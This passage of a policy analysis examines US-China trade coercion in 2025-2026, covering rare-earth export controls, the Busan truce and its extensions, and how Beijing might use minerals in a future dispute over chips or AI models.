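Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, most of them fairly common in the earth's crust. China's leverage comes mainly from the processing that follows mining.

1. **Mining.** China mines most of the world's supply, but other countries have ore too. The United States has a large mine at Mountain Pass in California.
2. **Separation.** The metals occur mixed together and are chemically so alike that a refinery may need hundreds of rounds of treatment with solvents to part them. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).
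3. **Magnets.** Manufacturers combine neodymium with iron and boron to make very strong magnets. A little dysprosium or terbium stops the magnets from weakening when they get hot. Both are among the seven elements that China put under licence in April.
4. **Components.** The magnets go into electric motors and sensors, including those that steer a car or adjust its seats. They also go into wind turbines and missiles.
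5. **Assembly.** A carmaker keeps small stocks of such parts and cannot finish a car without them.

In May 2025 China exported about three-quarters less magnet material than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan.

Withholding rare-earth magnets gave China more leverage than a tariff would have. Suppose a car sells for $40,000 and contains $50 worth of Chinese magnets. A 145 percent tariff on the magnets would add $72.50 to the cost, which the carmaker would hardly notice. If China withheld the magnets, the carmaker would lose the $40,000 sale.

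American officials seem to have missed this in April, when they judged the two sides' strength by the balance of trade. The United States bought about three times as much from China as it sold there, so it had far more imports to tax, and Bessent said Beijing was playing with "a pair of twos". That view would have been reasonable if China could only have replied with tariffs. They also seem to have expected Xi to ask for talks quickly. Trump said that month that Xi had called him, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry denied it.

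China's leverage is limited because using it gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the company that runs the Mountain Pass mine and guaranteed a minimum price for its rare earths. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and Ford had run short of magnets within weeks of the export controls.

### Autumn: the affiliates rule and the October controls

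On 29 September, two weeks after talks in Madrid had gone well, Washington issued its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, the same rule that set off the Nexperia dispute. American officials said it closed a loophole that had let blacklisted companies buy through subsidiaries. Beijing saw it as restricting thousands more Chinese companies in the middle of a truce.

China replied on 9 October with much broader controls. It added five rare earths to the seven it had restricted in April. From December, foreign companies would also need a Chinese licence to export products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the products' value. China would generally refuse licences for foreign military users, and would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Washington had long claimed the same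 kind of authority over foreign-made chips that relied on American technology.

The next day Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff from 1 November, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". He also said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi in South Korea as planned. American share prices fell 2.7 percent.

Greer said that his office learned of the Chinese controls from public sources and asked for a call, which the Chinese "deferred". China's commerce ministry said it had notified Washington beforehand through an existing dialogue on export controls. Whichever account is right, the US government was surprised by a measure that could have shut factories around the world, even though officials on both sides were in regular contact.

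Each side had again misjudged the other. Washington apparently did not expect a rule about company ownership to reopen the dispute over rare earths. Beijing had good reason, after the spring, to think that rare-earth controls would bring concessions, but it seems to have underestimated how alarming the new controls would look. They threatened European and Japanese manufacturers as much as American ones. Within days, China's commerce ministry said that the controls were not a ban and that ordinary civilian buyers would get licences. Trump softened too, writing on 12 October that people should not worry about China.

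Bessent and He agreed on a framework in Malaysia on 26 October. Trump and Xi approved it when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the 100 percent tariff never took effect. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Washington halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent and extended the Geneva suspension of 24 percentage points of tariffs for another year. Both sides suspended their new charges on each other's shipping, and China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years.

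### The truce in 2026

The two governments have disagreed about what Busan settled. The White House said general licences would amount to the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls dating back to 2023, but the April 2025 licensing has remained in force. S&P Global (2026) reported that when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that China would deal with shortages of materials including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Chinese statements did not mention rare earths. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) suggests that Beijing may have left them out to preserve its leverage. ABC News reported that in September the American side was still talking of returning shipments to "appropriate levels".

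Meanwhile, the United States lost some of its own leverage. The Supreme Court struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, including those on China, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The administration says it will replace them under Section 301, which permits tariffs against unfair trade practices after an investigation. China has warned that it will adjust its own tariffs in response, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

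The May summit also produced a Board of Trade, a standing body of officials from both governments that oversees trade in non-sensitive goods. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) thought the board could be one of the summit's most important results, because it might quietly settle disputes that would otherwise wait for the presidents. The board began operating in September and held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Its next step is a working group on agriculture, a subject far removed from advanced technology.

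On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent announced that the truce would run for two more months, until 10 January 2027. He said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China announced its side of the extension on 9 November, a day before the truce was due to expire. It kept its 10 percent tariff on American goods and continued to suspend the other 24 percentage points, the October controls and its sanctions on 27 American companies. On 24 November it also extended a separate suspension of curbs on other minerals until 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

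Trump said on 5 December that Xi would come to Florida for the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The truce ends less than four weeks after the summit. The two leaders have to finish a $60 billion package of reciprocal tariff cuts, apparently covering $30 billion of goods in each direction, and decide whether to extend the truce again. Washington's planned Section 301 tariffs could upset both.

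### Compared with the military crises

US tariffs on Chinese goods rose from 54 percent to 145 percent in a week. The damage came more slowly, as ships stopped sailing and stocks of magnets ran down, so leaders had weeks to change course. It was also clear who was responsible, because each government announced its own measures and usually said when they would take effect, much as China announced its missile tests in 1995 and 1996. Leaders in 2025 did not have to work out what had happened or whether anyone meant it, which is the hardest part of an AI incident.

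Trade channels held up better than military ones have in past crises. China has often suspended military talks after a confrontation, but the negotiators named in Geneva kept meeting through both rounds. Beijing probably values trade talks more because they can bring concessions such as lower tariffs, while a call about a collision mostly brings complaints. Even so, Xi took nine weeks to speak to Trump after the April tariffs, compared with the week Jiang made Clinton wait in 1999.

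The presidents' role also differed from 1999 and 2001, when they had to respond to incidents that neither had ordered. Trump personally ordered the American tariffs and threatened the extra 100 percent, so he could withdraw them without explaining an accident or blaming a subordinate. This made for a simpler settlement, in which neither side apologised and each suspended specific measures until a set date. But those suspensions can lapse, while China's release of the EP-3's crew in 2001 could not be reversed.

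### Restraint or successful coercion

One reading of 2025 is that mutual harm restrained both countries. Both rounds ended soon after the costs became plain, and Washington exempted smartphones and computers from its highest tariffs even at the peak in April. The truce has since survived serious provocations. China threatened countermeasures over the chip rule of November 2026 but extended its suspension of mineral curbs a week after the rule was published. On this view, two governments that can badly hurt each other's economies will find a way out of the next dispute.

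The other reading is that each side learned coercion works. China restricted rare earths in April, and American tariffs fell in May. In October it threatened a far larger restriction and got the affiliates rule suspended. Trump could equally conclude that his 100 percent tariff had made China shelve its new controls. Neither side gave up the means to coerce the other again. Desrochers, Kine and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s do-no-harm summit with Xi*, found little sign that the September meeting had loosened China's hold on critical minerals, and judged that it had mainly given Washington more time.

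The coercion reading explains October better. If China had learned only caution from the harm of the spring, it would hardly have answered a technical rule with controls on factories all over the world. The restraint reading explains 2026 better, including the mild response to the chip rule. Both readings can be true, since a government may threaten severe harm because it expects the other to back off rather than accept it. Such threats work only while each government correctly judges how much the other will bear and both remain vulnerable, and each is spending heavily to become less so. If the United States had its own magnet factories, it would have less to fear from China and might take greater risks.

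### A crisis over chips or AI models

The October controls show how Beijing might respond to a severe American restriction on chips or models. It could refuse rare earths to companies that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines, which would affect Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as well as the United States. China has already written such a rule, which it has suspended but not repealed.

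China's suspensions expire on 10 and 27 January, shortly before the mid-February deadline for data centres serving Chinese AI companies to have American licences. Beijing could easily make the next extension depend on relief from the chip rule.

It is less clear who would negotiate a dispute over chips. Washington kept its most advanced chips out of the September trade talks, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). The Board of Trade covers only non-sensitive goods, and the AI incident channel is meant for accidents. Such a dispute would therefore probably go straight to Bessent and He, or to the presidents. Busan is somewhat encouraging, because Washington suspended an export control there as part of a bargain, even though American officials often say such controls are not negotiable.

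Some AI measures would be harder to reverse than a tariff. Importers can resume buying when a tariff falls, and in some cases get a refund. A Chinese laboratory that lost its computing power for six months could not recover that time, and Washington could not recall a model once someone had copied it. If leaders believed that six months might decide who led in AI, they would be less willing to accept a truce that left the restriction in place while officials talked.

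The peaceful outcome in 2025 adds no evidence on whether the two governments can stop a military confrontation from becoming a war. No troops were in danger or in a position to fire by mistake, and a leader who waited a week lost money but no forces. The dispute's closest link to fighting is that American missiles need the same magnets as cars. A long cutoff would run down the Pentagon's supplies, and if it came during a standoff over Taiwan, American commanders might argue for acting before they ran short. This did not happen in 2025, when both cutoffs were brief and the Taiwan Strait was comparatively quiet.
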